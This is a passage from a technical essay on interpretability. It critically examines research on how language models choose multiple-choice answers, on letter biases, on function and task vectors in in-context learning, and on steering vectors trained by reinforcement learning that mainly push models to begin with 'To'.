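Alternatively, the model may judge each option as it processes it. Some researchers have proposed a "correct answer feature", a direction in the activations at the end of each option that represents how correct the option is. Later heads would only have to find the option with the highest value.

Correct answer features can't form on the options if the options come before the question. When the model processes "Paris", the question about the capital of France is still to come, so the activations there can't reflect whether "Paris" is right. One researcher used this fact to test the proposal in three Llama 3 models, each on a kind of question that it answered with at least 90% accuracy whether the question or the options came first. For each order, the researcher listed the heads that together supplied 80% of the direct effect on the right answer.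 The lists were nearly identical, and the strongest heads ranked the same. The researcher concluded that correct answer features can't be the main mechanism, since the same heads contribute to the answer on prompts where such features are impossible.

The conclusion doesn't follow if these heads only write the answer. Suppose the second option is right. The same letter head could receive the choice by two different routes:

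| Order | How the model might choose | What reaches the letter head | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | A correct answer feature draws attention to the second option | "Second item" | "B" |
| Options first | Heads at the end compare the question with each option | "Second item" | "B" |

A list of heads with large direct effects leaves out most of what happens before the last column. Such a list would not have shown that Chinchilla's main content gatherer is important, because that head's direct effect is small. The author acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that a correct-answer feature could act through indirect effects or through the same heads.

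The choice of test cases could also hide a difference. The experiment used only combinations of model and question type that worked in both orders. On another kind of question, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81% with the question first to 44% with the options first. Models may rely more on correct answer features in the cases the experiment left out, though the options-first order might also be harder for other reasons.

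Patching would be a more direct test. A researcher could take two question-first prompts with the same options, one asking for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy, and copy the activations on the options' text from the first prompt into the second. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", those activations carry information about which option is right. In options-first prompts, the activations on the options' text are the same for both questions, because nothing before them differs, so copying them can't change the answer.

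The experiment shows that these models can answer without correct answer features, and that the final heads work with either order. It doesn't show whether the models use such features when the question comes first.

### GPT-2's pull toward "A"

Li and Gao (2025), in *Anchored Answers*, studied a case in which models clearly fail to choose an answer. They gave the four GPT-2 models questions with two to five options in which the right answer was never "A". They also made up questions and options from random characters or random words, so these questions had no right answer.

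| Model | "A" on five sets of real questions | "A" on random characters | "A" on random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32–63% | 70% | 65% |
| Medium | 82–97% | 69% | 82% |
| Large | 98–100% | 99% | 95% |
| XL | 17–98% | 96% | 100% |

The preference remains when there is nothing to answer, as expected from an output bias. One set of real questions used the indirect-object task from earlier sections, with the two names as options. GPT-2 small normally does this task well, but in this format it chose "A" on 45.5% of questions.

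Li and Gao traced the bias mainly to a few neurons in late MLP layers, such as one in layer 9 of the small model. That neuron most strongly promotes "The", "This", "A" and "There". In the medium model, the main neuron promotes "a", "an" and "another". This suggests that part of the bias toward "A" may come from the models starting a sentence with the English article rather than choosing an option. In Li and Gao's example prompt, GPT-2 small ranked "The", "On" and "I" just below "A". But in the large model, the main neuron promotes "A" along with words and fragments that begin with A, so the article is probably not the whole explanation.

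To repair the bias, they changed a neuron's output vector $\mathbf{v}$ to

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u}_A + 8\,\mathbf{u}_y ,$$

where $y$ is one of the letters B to E. Editing the layer 9 neuron this way raised GPT-2 small's accuracy to 100% on all five sets, counting only questions where it had originally answered "A". This can't be a simple removal of bias. The set on commonsense knowledge has five options, and one would not expect such a small model to know every answer. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 small averaged only about 47% across the five sets.

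The results with smaller multipliers in place of 8 help to explain what happened:

| Multiplier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on science questions | 1% | 17% | 64% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Accuracy on commonsense questions | 1% | 14% | 65% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

If the edit raised B to E equally, then once "A" had lost its lead, accuracy would level off at the share of questions on which the model already ranked the right letter above the other three. Instead it reaches 100%. The most likely explanation is that $y$ was the right letter for each question, which is what the same notation means elsewhere in the paper. The edit would then put the answer into the model. Li and Gao report similar accuracy on held-out questions without access to the right answers, but a single fixed edit could do this only if the model already ranked B to E almost perfectly.

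The result on the indirect-object questions would be uninformative in any case, because the right answer was always "B" and a constant push toward "B" is enough for a perfect score. A better test would apply one fixed edit to a set of questions whose right answers cover every position, including "A".

Li and Gao also found heads that attend more to "A" than to the right letter. They swapped the attention weights on these two letters, which again requires knowing the answer. Swapping them in one head of GPT-2 medium raised accuracy on the indirect-object questions by 92 percentage points, but for most heads it made almost no difference. The evidence that particular neurons and heads favour "A" is therefore much stronger than the evidence that correcting them lets GPT-2 choose the answer.

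### Heads that respond to the option symbols

The choice of symbols affects larger models too. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) changed only the labels, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on a reading test fell from 80% with A–D to 54% with i–iv. LLaMA2-70B varied less, scoring between 80% and 85% on the same test across four sets of symbols.

To find the heads involved, Yang and colleagues replaced the output of each head in LLaMA2-7B with the output it gives when the same question uses different symbols, holding the other heads fixed. A few heads, mostly in layers 15 to 25, had much larger effects than the rest. The two strongest attend mainly to the option symbols, and one of them attends most to the symbol the model goes on to choose. Yang and colleagues conclude that these heads make the model depend too much on the symbols.

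This method would also pick out an unbiased letter head. If such a head copies "B" from the original prompt and "2" from the altered one, swapping its outputs will greatly lower the logit of "B". The large effect shows that the head writes symbols, but it doesn't show that the head favours some symbols over others.

Setting the heads' outputs to zero gives better support for the paper's conclusion, because accuracy rose slightly instead of falling. If the letter heads were useful and nothing could substitute for them, removing them should have lowered accuracy a lot. But LLaMA2-7B answered only 37% of the MMLU questions correctly when the options were labelled A to D, so a head that accurately writes the model's choice will usually write a wrong letter. Other heads may also compensate when these are removed. Replacing each head's output with its average over a set of prompts that places the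 right answer in each position equally often would show whether the harm comes from a constant preference.

### Removing a letter preference by moving the options

If a model has a fixed preference for certain letters, one can estimate it by asking the same question several times and moving each option to every letter in turn. Suppose the logit of letter $\ell$ is the sum of a preference $\beta_\ell$ for the letter and a score $s_o$ for the option $o$ that currently has that letter. With $K$ options and $K$ rotations, each letter's average logit is

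$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{o}(\beta_\ell + s_o) = \beta_\ell + \bar s .$$

The average option score $\bar s$ is the same for every letter, so the differences between the averages come only from the letter preferences. We can compute these differences without knowing the right answer.

Suppose a model adds 2 to the logit of "A" and nothing to the logits of "B" and "C". When asked for the capital of France, it gives "Paris" a score of 1.5, "Rome" 0.5 and "Oslo" 0.

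| Options A, B, C | Logits of A, B, C | Answer | Logits after subtracting 2 from "A" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, Paris, Oslo | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | Rome | 0.5, 1.5, 0 | Paris |
| Oslo, Rome, Paris | 2, 0.5, 1.5 | Oslo | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | Paris |
| Paris, Oslo, Rome | 3.5, 0, 0.5 | Paris | 1.5, 0, 0.5 | Paris |
| Average | 2.67, 0.67, 0.67 | | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | |

The average for "A" is 2 higher than the others. Subtracting 2 from the score for "A" raises the model's accuracy from one in three to all three. If the preference is the same on every question, one can estimate it on a few questions and subtract it on the rest, without running each of those several times.

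*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) introduced a method of this kind, PriDe, which estimates a model's prior preference for each letter without labelled answers and separates it from the prediction. The method adds little computation, and its estimates carry over from one subject area to another. The paper attributes the uneven choices mainly to preferences for particular letters and partly to preferences for particular positions. The position preferences vary more between models and tasks.

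The rotations in the example can't separate these two causes, because "A" always labels the first option. Printing the letters in a different order, such as C, A, B, would separate them. Rotation also works only if the preference is the same for every question. If a model favors "A" only when it is unsure, subtracting the average will correct too little on hard questions and too much on easy ones.

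The same averaging works on a single component, using its direct logit attribution to each letter instead of the model's logits. A neuron that always promotes "A" would have a high average for "A" and vary little between rotations. A correct letter head would have similar averages for all the letters, but on each rotation it would promote the letter assigned to "Paris". Neither this test nor patching from a prompt with a different answer would show whether the head also chose "Paris".

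## Do the vectors behind in-context learning carry the task or only its possible answers?

A language model can often do a new task after reading a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. For instance, it may continue "hot: cold, up: down, big:" with "small". This is in-context learning. Researchers can extract a vector from the model's activations on such prompts, add it to the activations on a prompt without examples, and often get the model to do the task. For tasks with many possible answers, such as finding antonyms, the vector does more than promote a fixed list of words. For tasks with two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", most of the evidence would look the same if the vector only promoted both labels.

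### What the examples can teach

Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one. The examples show both the set of labels and which reviews get which label. Pan and colleagues (2023) used "task recognition" for picking up the label set and "task learning" for picking up the mapping from texts to labels. A model that already learned in training to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones may need only task recognition.

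Yang and colleagues (2025) trace this split to experiments that altered the examples. Researchers including Min and colleagues (2022) and Pan and colleagues scrambled which label went with which text, or replaced meaningful labels with symbols such as "0", and models still got a fair share of answers right. Scrambled examples can't teach the right mapping, so any success with them must come from the label set, the format and what the model had already learned. With arbitrary symbols, the model has to learn the mapping from the examples, because nothing in its training ties "0" to unfavourable reviews.

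### How to build a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the final position. For each task, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each and averaged every head's output at the final position. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a country might be paired with the wrong capital, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from the correct prompts. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

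They did this for every head, averaged the rise over many tasks (18 for the model GPT-J), and kept the heads with the largest rise (ten for GPT-J). Write $\bar{\mathbf{o}}_h^{\,t}$ for the average output of head $h$ on correct prompts for task $t$, and $H$ for the chosen heads. The function vector for the task is

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{\mathbf{o}}_h^{\,t} .$$

Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at the final position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

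| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so the vector restores a bit more than half of that ability when the prompt has no examples. The results were similar without that filter. The vector also works in ordinary prose. After text such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym of x 1.5% of the time by itself and 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector.

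Todd and colleagues chose the heads by how much they raised the probability of the right answer. A head that promotes every possible answer also raises that probability, so this method could select heads that only add output bias. But the shuffled examples already show what kind of word should come next, so a head that only promotes that kind of word can raise the probability less.

Averaging matters more for interpreting the vector, because it keeps only the part of each head's output that stays constant across the task's prompts. Because the function vector is fixed, it can produce "small" for "big" and "big" for "small" only if later layers combine it with the question.

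### Does the vector only promote output words?

One can decode a function vector by applying the unembedding to it, as the logit lens does with the residual stream. The vector for capital cities decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the one for plurals to words such as "cards" and "stocks". The vector may therefore only promote words of the right kind, while the model's existing associations determine which of them it outputs. "France" probably raises the logit of "Paris" already, so a general push toward capitals could be enough to make "Paris" the answer.

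Some vectors don't fit this description. The English-to-French vector decodes to nonsense, and the antonym vector decodes to words that suggest reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart". Todd and colleagues also give several arguments against the description.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" reports that adding a function vector has the largest effect in the early and middle layers. The effect drops steeply about two-thirds of the way through the network and is close to zero in the last layers. If the vector promoted words directly, adding it in the last layers should still work, because the residual stream would carry it to the unembedding. This is good evidence that later layers have to process the vector, but it doesn't show that they combine it with the question. They could also turn a signal for "capital city" into the same push toward all capitals on every prompt. The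 norm of the residual stream also tends to grow with depth, so a vector of fixed length may have less effect near the end for that reason alone. Scaling the vector up in late layers would control for this.

Todd and colleagues also tried to rebuild each vector from the words it decodes to. They searched for a new vector that gave the same probabilities as the original to the top 100 tokens, or to the whole vocabulary. They then used it in place of the original in GPT-J, on prompts without examples.

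| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, capitalisation and French, the top 100 tokens recover almost none of the effect. For capital cities they recover most of it, although the result varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 18.5 points). Much of the effect on that task may therefore come from making the names of capitals more likely.

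The last column shows that vectors rebuilt from all the tokens do nearly as well as the original vectors on French and fairly well on antonyms. This is only weak support for the objection, because matching the decoded probabilities of every token comes close to copying the vector, including whatever else it carries. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 entries in its residual stream, so the full list of probabilities nearly determines the vector's direction, except for parts that the unembedding almost ignores, such as the directions that entropy neurons use.

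More direct evidence comes from which words gain probability when one adds the vector to a particular question. For South Africa, the log-probability of "Pret" (the start of "Pretoria") rose by 4.7 and that of "London" by 1.3, so the logit difference between them moved 3.4 toward Pretoria. For Syria, "Damascus" gained the most, 4.9. "Pret" wasn't among the five largest gains, so it gained at most 3.8, while "London" gained 2.2. The same logit difference moved at most 1.6 toward Pretoria. A constant push would have moved it equally on both questions. The vector promoted other South African cities almost as much as Pretoria, so its effect may be closer to "cities of this country" than to "capital of this country". Todd and colleagues show this breakdown for only a few questions.

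I think the most convincing case is a pair of tasks with the same possible answers. In one, the model gives the next item in a sequence of days, months, letters or numbers, and in the other it gives the previous item.

| Question | GPT-J alone | With "next item" vector | With "previous item" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
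| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |

Promoting the days of the week can't explain why one vector gives "Monday" and the other "Saturday". Todd and colleagues use such sequences, and antonyms, to make the related point that the function vector can't be a simple offset between words. If adding a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the embedding of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then $2\mathbf{v}$ would have to be zero, so adding $\mathbf{v}$ couldn't change either word.

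### Two labels or thousands of answers

These arguments are strongest when a task has many possible answers. A model that picked at random from thousands of adjectives would almost never find the right antonym, so an accuracy of 48.2% requires a mechanism that depends on the question. Part of that mechanism may be the model's existing association between "big" and "small", but promoting the 100 top words wasn't enough to trigger it.

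With two labels, random guessing already gives 50% accuracy, and a model may need very little help to do better. In the earlier film-review example, the model ranked the right label above the wrong one but ranked "the" above both, so raising both labels' scores equally was enough to correct its answers. If later layers produce this increase, the vector will also stop working when inserted late, as a function vector does.

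The sentiment vector in GPT-J decodes to "positive" and "negative", with "neutral" in fifth place, as expected if the vector promotes the label set. But it had little effect on accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, so it doesn't show that promoting the labels is enough to raise accuracy either.

The comparison of "next" and "previous" suggests a better test. One could build one vector from ordinary sentiment examples and another from examples with the labels swapped, so that favourable reviews are "negative". Both sets use the same labels, so the two vectors should give the same answers on new reviews if they carry only the labels, whereas the second should reverse the model's answers if they carry the mapping. The test needs a model that can follow swapped labels when the examples are in the prompt, because otherwise there would be no new mapping to extract.

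### Two scores for attention heads

Yang and colleagues tried to find separate heads for recognising the label set and for choosing a label. They tested six models, ranging from 3 billion to 34 billion parameters, on seven classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt. Four of the datasets had two labels, two had three, and one had six.

Their method, Task Subspace Logit Attribution, starts from the span of the labels' unembedding vectors, meaning every vector that one can make by adding multiples of them together. With two labels, the span is a plane. Let $P$ be the projection onto the span, which keeps the part of a vector that lies within it, and let $\mathbf{o}$ be a head's output at the final position. The task recognition score is the length of that part:

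$$\text{TR} = \lVert P\mathbf{o} \rVert .$$

The task learning score is the logit difference that the head creates between the correct label $y^*$ and the average wrong label, divided by the recognition score:

$$\text{TL} = \frac{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \neq y^*} \mathbf{o}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{y^*} - \mathbf{u}_y)}{\lVert P\mathbf{o} \rVert} .$$

In an invented example, the residual stream has three entries, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0.5, 0) for "positive" and (1, −0.5, 0) for "negative". Their span is the set of vectors whose third entry is 0. The review to be classified is favourable, so "positive" is correct.

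| Head | Output | "Positive" | "Negative" | TR | TL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.1, 2) | 3.05 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| B | (0, 1, 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | (3, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 3.61 | 0.55 |
| D | (−3, 0, 1) | −3 | −3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Head A adds nearly the same amount, about 3, to the logits of both labels, so it has a high recognition score and a learning score near zero. Head B has a low recognition score and a high learning score, as one would expect of a correct letter head in a multiple-choice question. Ranking heads by how much they add to the correct label's logit would put A far above B.

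Heads C and D show what the scores leave out. Head C separates the labels twice as much as B, but its learning score is lower because it also promotes both labels. The learning score measures a proportion, so even a head with a tiny output can get a perfect score. Head D pushes against both labels but has the same recognition score as A, because that score is based on a length, which can't be negative. Yang and colleagues give the range of the learning score as −1 to 1, which is correct in this example because the difference between the two unembedding vectors has length 1. In general, the limit in either direction is the length of the average difference between the correct label's unembedding vector and those of the other labels.

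A head that always favours "positive" can still have a high learning score on one prompt. Yang and colleagues add up each head's scores over 50 prompts, which cancels a constant preference only if the labels are balanced. They used the first 50 questions in each dataset, and the labels of those questions may not be balanced.

They present the method as an improvement on scoring heads by the logits each head adds to the labels themselves, an approach they attribute to the Chinchilla study of multiple-choice answering. One of their objections is that the total added to all the labels depends on the exact words. A head might promote "positive" and "negative" but not "favourable" and "unfavourable", even though the task is the same. To check this, they chose heads using the first pair of labels, then removed those heads on prompts with the second pair. In every model but one, removing the heads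 with high recognition scores had a larger effect than removing those chosen by the older method.

Their other objection is that a head may promote the wrong labels along with the correct one. In Llama-3-8B, the heads that added most to the correct label's logit overlapped heavily with those that had the highest recognition scores, and removing them didn't reduce the model to guessing among the labels. This is a fair criticism of using the correct label's logit alone, but it doesn't apply to the measure that Lieberum and colleagues used to rank Chinchilla's components, which subtracts the average logit over all four letters.

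### Induction heads and the label set

Yang and colleagues then asked what induction heads do in these prompts, identifying them by how much attention they pay to the examples' labels from the final position. The top 3% of induction heads overlapped much more with the top recognition heads than with the top learning heads. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% by recognition score but only around the middle by learning score, as randomly chosen heads would. They conclude that induction heads help mainly by promoting the label set.

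I think that's plausible, but the definition makes part of the result unsurprising. A head that attends to "positive" and "negative" in the examples and copies them will write into the span of those labels. Todd and colleagues used a stricter test, which measures whether a head finds the earlier copy of a token in a repeated random sequence. The ten heads in GPT-J's function vectors attend mostly to the examples' answers, but only three scored highly on this test. In Llama-3-8B, the recognition heads and induction heads also can't be largely the same, because the top 3% of recognition heads were in layer 26 of 32 on average, while the top induction heads were in layer 17.

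Removing heads gives stronger evidence that recognition and choice are separate. A model's accuracy can fall because it picks the wrong label or because it stops answering with a label at all, so Yang and colleagues measured the share of answers that came from the label set. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama-3-8B lowered this share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share by only about 10%. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads.

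They repeated the experiment with altered examples. When they jumbled the characters in the example texts, so that no mapping could be learned from them, removing the learning heads made little difference, but removing the recognition heads was still very damaging. When they replaced the labels with numbers, the pattern reversed.

In the experiment with numbers, recognition heads mattered less when the labels were "0" and "1", which suggests that they promote labels with a familiar meaning rather than whatever labels the examples contain. They aren't tied to a single pair of words, though, because in the Llama models the recognition heads from one sentiment dataset were also important on several other datasets with different labels.

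"Task learning" may be a misleading name too. On ordinary prompts, the examples match what the model learned in training, so a head that detects sentiment gets the same score as one that learns the mapping from the examples. When Yang and colleagues swapped the labels in the examples, removing the learning heads raised accuracy. They had expected this because the swap invalidates the mapping these heads capture. If that's right, the heads carry a mapping the model already had, which interferes when the examples show a different one.

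### Steering with recognition heads and learning heads

Yang and colleagues built two vectors for each dataset in the same way as a function vector, one from the top 3% of recognition heads and one from the top 3% of learning heads. They added each vector at the middle layer on prompts without examples. In Llama-3-8B, the recognition vector raised accuracy to about the level the model reaches with eight examples, while the learning vector helped less. In the two Qwen models, the vectors did equally well. Yang and colleagues point out that these models already scored above 20% without either vector, so they had less need to be steered toward the labels.

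The recognition vector's success fits the invented example of a model that ranked the labels correctly but answered "the". The real model can mostly choose between the labels already, and the vector makes it answer with one of them. In geometric measurements, the output of the recognition heads turns the residual stream toward the span of the labels, and the output of the learning heads increases the logit difference between right and wrong labels. These results add only weak support, because Yang and colleagues chose the heads by closely related measures.

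We can infer little about the learning heads from the learning vector's poor result. Head B in the example adds 1 to the positive-minus-negative difference on a favourable review and should subtract 1 on an unfavourable one. Averaging its output over a balanced set of reviews cancels these effects, so we would expect the vector to do badly even if the heads were essential. Patching a learning head's output from one review into another with the opposite sentiment would be a fairer test.

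The ranking changed for open-ended writing. Yang and colleagues asked models to write a positive or negative film review and had another language model rate the reviews from 0 to 10. Reviews steered with the learning vector got higher ratings than those steered with the recognition vector or a vector from random heads. In a 34-billion-parameter Yi model, however, steering made the reviews worse than no steering. In one sample from Llama-3-8B, the recognition vector made the model repeat the instruction, while the learning vector produced a bland but recognisable positive review.

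Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that learning heads carry the mapping. But for this task they defined the learning score with the direction from "negative" to "positive" on every prompt, whichever kind of review was requested. A head that always promotes "positive" would get a high score, so the method may have selected heads for output bias. A text also gets a higher rating just for being a film review. Separate ratings for positive and negative requests would show whether the vector makes the model write the kind of review requested or just positive ones.

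### A task vector as one blended example

Another method replaces the whole residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt that has examples, instead of adding the outputs of selected heads. The inserted vector is usually called a task vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example that blends all the examples in the prompt.

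They derived this from a simplified transformer whose attention layers have no softmax. It has to learn a linear rule, $\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{x}$, from examples of the form "$\mathbf{x}$ → $\mathbf{y}$", with a different $W$ in each prompt. In the solutions they analysed, the position of the arrow collects a weighted sum of the inputs, $\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i \beta_i \mathbf{x}_i$, and of the outputs, $\bar{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_i \beta_i \mathbf{y}_i$. When one moves this vector to a prompt without examples, a one-layer model's prediction for a new input is proportional to

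$$\bar{\mathbf{y}}\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}) .$$

This may explain why so many function vectors decode to output words. If the examples end in "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid", then $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ is a blend of the vectors for capital cities. But this explanation is extrapolated from a very simple model, and it doesn't account for the vectors for French or antonyms.

In this model, the vector comes close to being an output bias, because the prediction always points along $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ and the question affects only its size and sign. With two labels, the sign could be enough to identify the right label. If $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ points from "negative" to "positive" and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ points from unfavourable to favourable reviews, the prediction points toward the right label each time. A blended example could therefore carry a simple two-label mapping as well as the labels.

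Dong and colleagues predicted that a task vector would fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "B" to "b" in the same prompt. A single blended example can't map one vector to another and back unless the two are equal or opposite. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the accuracy with ten examples, then with the task vector.

| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
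|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.82, 0.70 | 0.54, 0.35 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.94, 0.89 | 0.76, 0.51 |
| Antonyms | | | 0.83, 0.73 |

On the mixed letter task, the model with the task vector could find the right letter but not the right case. It seems that the question determines the letter and the vector its case, but the vector no longer settles the case when the examples contain both. This roughly fits the idea that the vector mainly specifies the kind of answer.

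The theory doesn't fully explain these results. A prediction that always points along $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either, but the task vector scored 0.91 on that task. Dong and colleagues explain the success on antonyms by treating them as opposite vectors, which fits their proof for a single pair but not for many unrelated pairs. Real models must do more with a task vector than the one-layer formula allows.

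### A test with negation

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tests GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, one with three possible answers and one whose answer is different in each sentence. The first task was to find the sentence's negation word, which was always "not", "no" or "n't". The second was to find the part of the sentence that this word negates, such as "call customer service often" in "I do not call customer service often".

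The experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly when given ten examples. Without examples, function vectors and task vectors brought accuracy on the first task to about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. On the second task, accuracy ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format.

A vector could produce the high scores for finding the negation word without carrying the concept of negation. It might only need to promote "not", "no" and "n't", if the model also tends to repeat words from the sentence. Even with ten examples, the models found the right word in only 62.0% and 64.3% of all sentences, while a simple baseline scored 64.7%.

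The failure on the second task is harder to interpret. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may not infer the concept from examples, or may have trouble recognising a task whose answer has several words. A large number of possible answers can't fully explain the failure, because vectors for antonyms worked in the same experiment. To separate these explanations, one could use sentences that contain two different negation words and build one vector from examples that ask for the first word and another from examples that ask for the second. Both vectors would have the same possible answers, so only a vector that carries the rule could make the model choose the right word.

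## Can training add a push toward certain tokens that passes for better reasoning?

Yes, such a push can account for at least part of a gain that looks like better reasoning. Adding one trained vector at the last layer of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B doubled its average score on six mathematics tests. Most of that gain came from making the model begin its solutions with the word "To". The vector changes which solution the model goes on to write, but it does none of the mathematics itself.

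### Training one vector per layer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used it in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* to train steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream. They froze every weight in four models and trained only one vector per layer. The model wrote several solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it gave the right answer inside a box (a typesetting command that marks the final answer) and 0 otherwise.

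The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, after training on other problems from the same set.

| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

On MATH, a harder set, the vectors took Qwen2.5-1.5B from 1.5% to 51.4%, while training all the weights took it only to 44.5%.

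Some of these gains probably come from the format. The tests used the same scoring rule, so a model that solved a problem but left its answer outside a box got no credit. The score of 0.6% may therefore be a poor measure of how much arithmetic Qwen2.5-1.5B could do before training.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. They acknowledge that this rests on a working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features already in the network. A later experiment with arbitrary codes shows that this assumption is doubtful. A more direct way to test the conclusion is to find out what a trained vector does.

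### Beginning with "To"

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time, so that vectors at different layers couldn't work together. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, both with sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

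| | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the last-layer vector closed just over half of the gap between the untouched and fully trained Qwen models, and with greedy decoding it closed about two-thirds. No later layer processes this vector, so it is an output bias, in this case one that covers the whole vocabulary at every position in the solution.

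The token "To" had the unembedding vector closest in direction to the vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). On 1,000 problems, the vector raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, and almost all of this increase came at the start of the solution.

A constant push toward a token can act mainly at one position because it hardly changes the token's probability where the token is very unlikely. Adding 3 to the logit of "To" would raise its probability from 20% to 83% at the start of a solution, but only from 0.001% to 0.02% in the middle of an equation.

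Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt, so the untouched model had to continue from it. This raised accuracy by 10–11 points with either way of choosing tokens, about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector. When they repeated the training on a second set of problems, the last-layer vector again favoured "To".

The result for Llama is weaker. With sampling, the last-layer vector closed only about a fifth of the gap to full training. The tokens it most resembled were "final" and "Step", with cosine similarities of 0.12 and 0.11, and it mainly made "Step" more likely as the first token. Adding "Step" to the prompt improved the untouched model, and with greedy decoding this prefix did better than the vector, which gained 0.1 points. The vector probably did worse because it also disturbs tokens later in the solution, while the prefix acts only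 once.

### Where the mathematics happens

Let $x$ be a problem and $f$ the first token of the solution. The chance that the model solves the problem is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x) = \sum_f P(f\mid x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid x, f).$$

Adding "To" to the prompt sets $P(\text{To}\mid x)$ to 1. It can't change $P(\text{correct}\mid x,\text{To})$, the chance that the unmodified model solves the problem after beginning with "To", and all the calculation that goes into solving it is reflected in this second probability.

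Suppose a model begins with "To" in 20% of its attempts at a problem. It succeeds in 45% of those attempts and in 10% of the others, so its overall success rate is 17%. If it always begins with "To", its success rate rises to 45%, although it is no better at continuing from "To" than before.

The vector and the prefix both raise accuracy, so either is useful to someone who wants correct answers. But the gain from the prefix is not evidence that training taught the model new mathematics, because the original model makes the same gain without that training.

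Promoting "To" differs from the constant pushes in the yes-or-no examples, which raised accuracy by moving margins across a threshold. "To" isn't a possible answer, and promoting it could help whether the right answer is 7 or 12, so balancing the answers would not reveal the push. A better control is to give the untouched model the same opening and credit training only with any gain beyond what the opening alone produces.

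The experiment doesn't establish why "To" helps. It may lead the model into a worked solution, such as "To find the area, we first …", when the model would otherwise have begun less usefully. Prefixing other common openings would show whether the effect is specific to "To".

### Through the last layer

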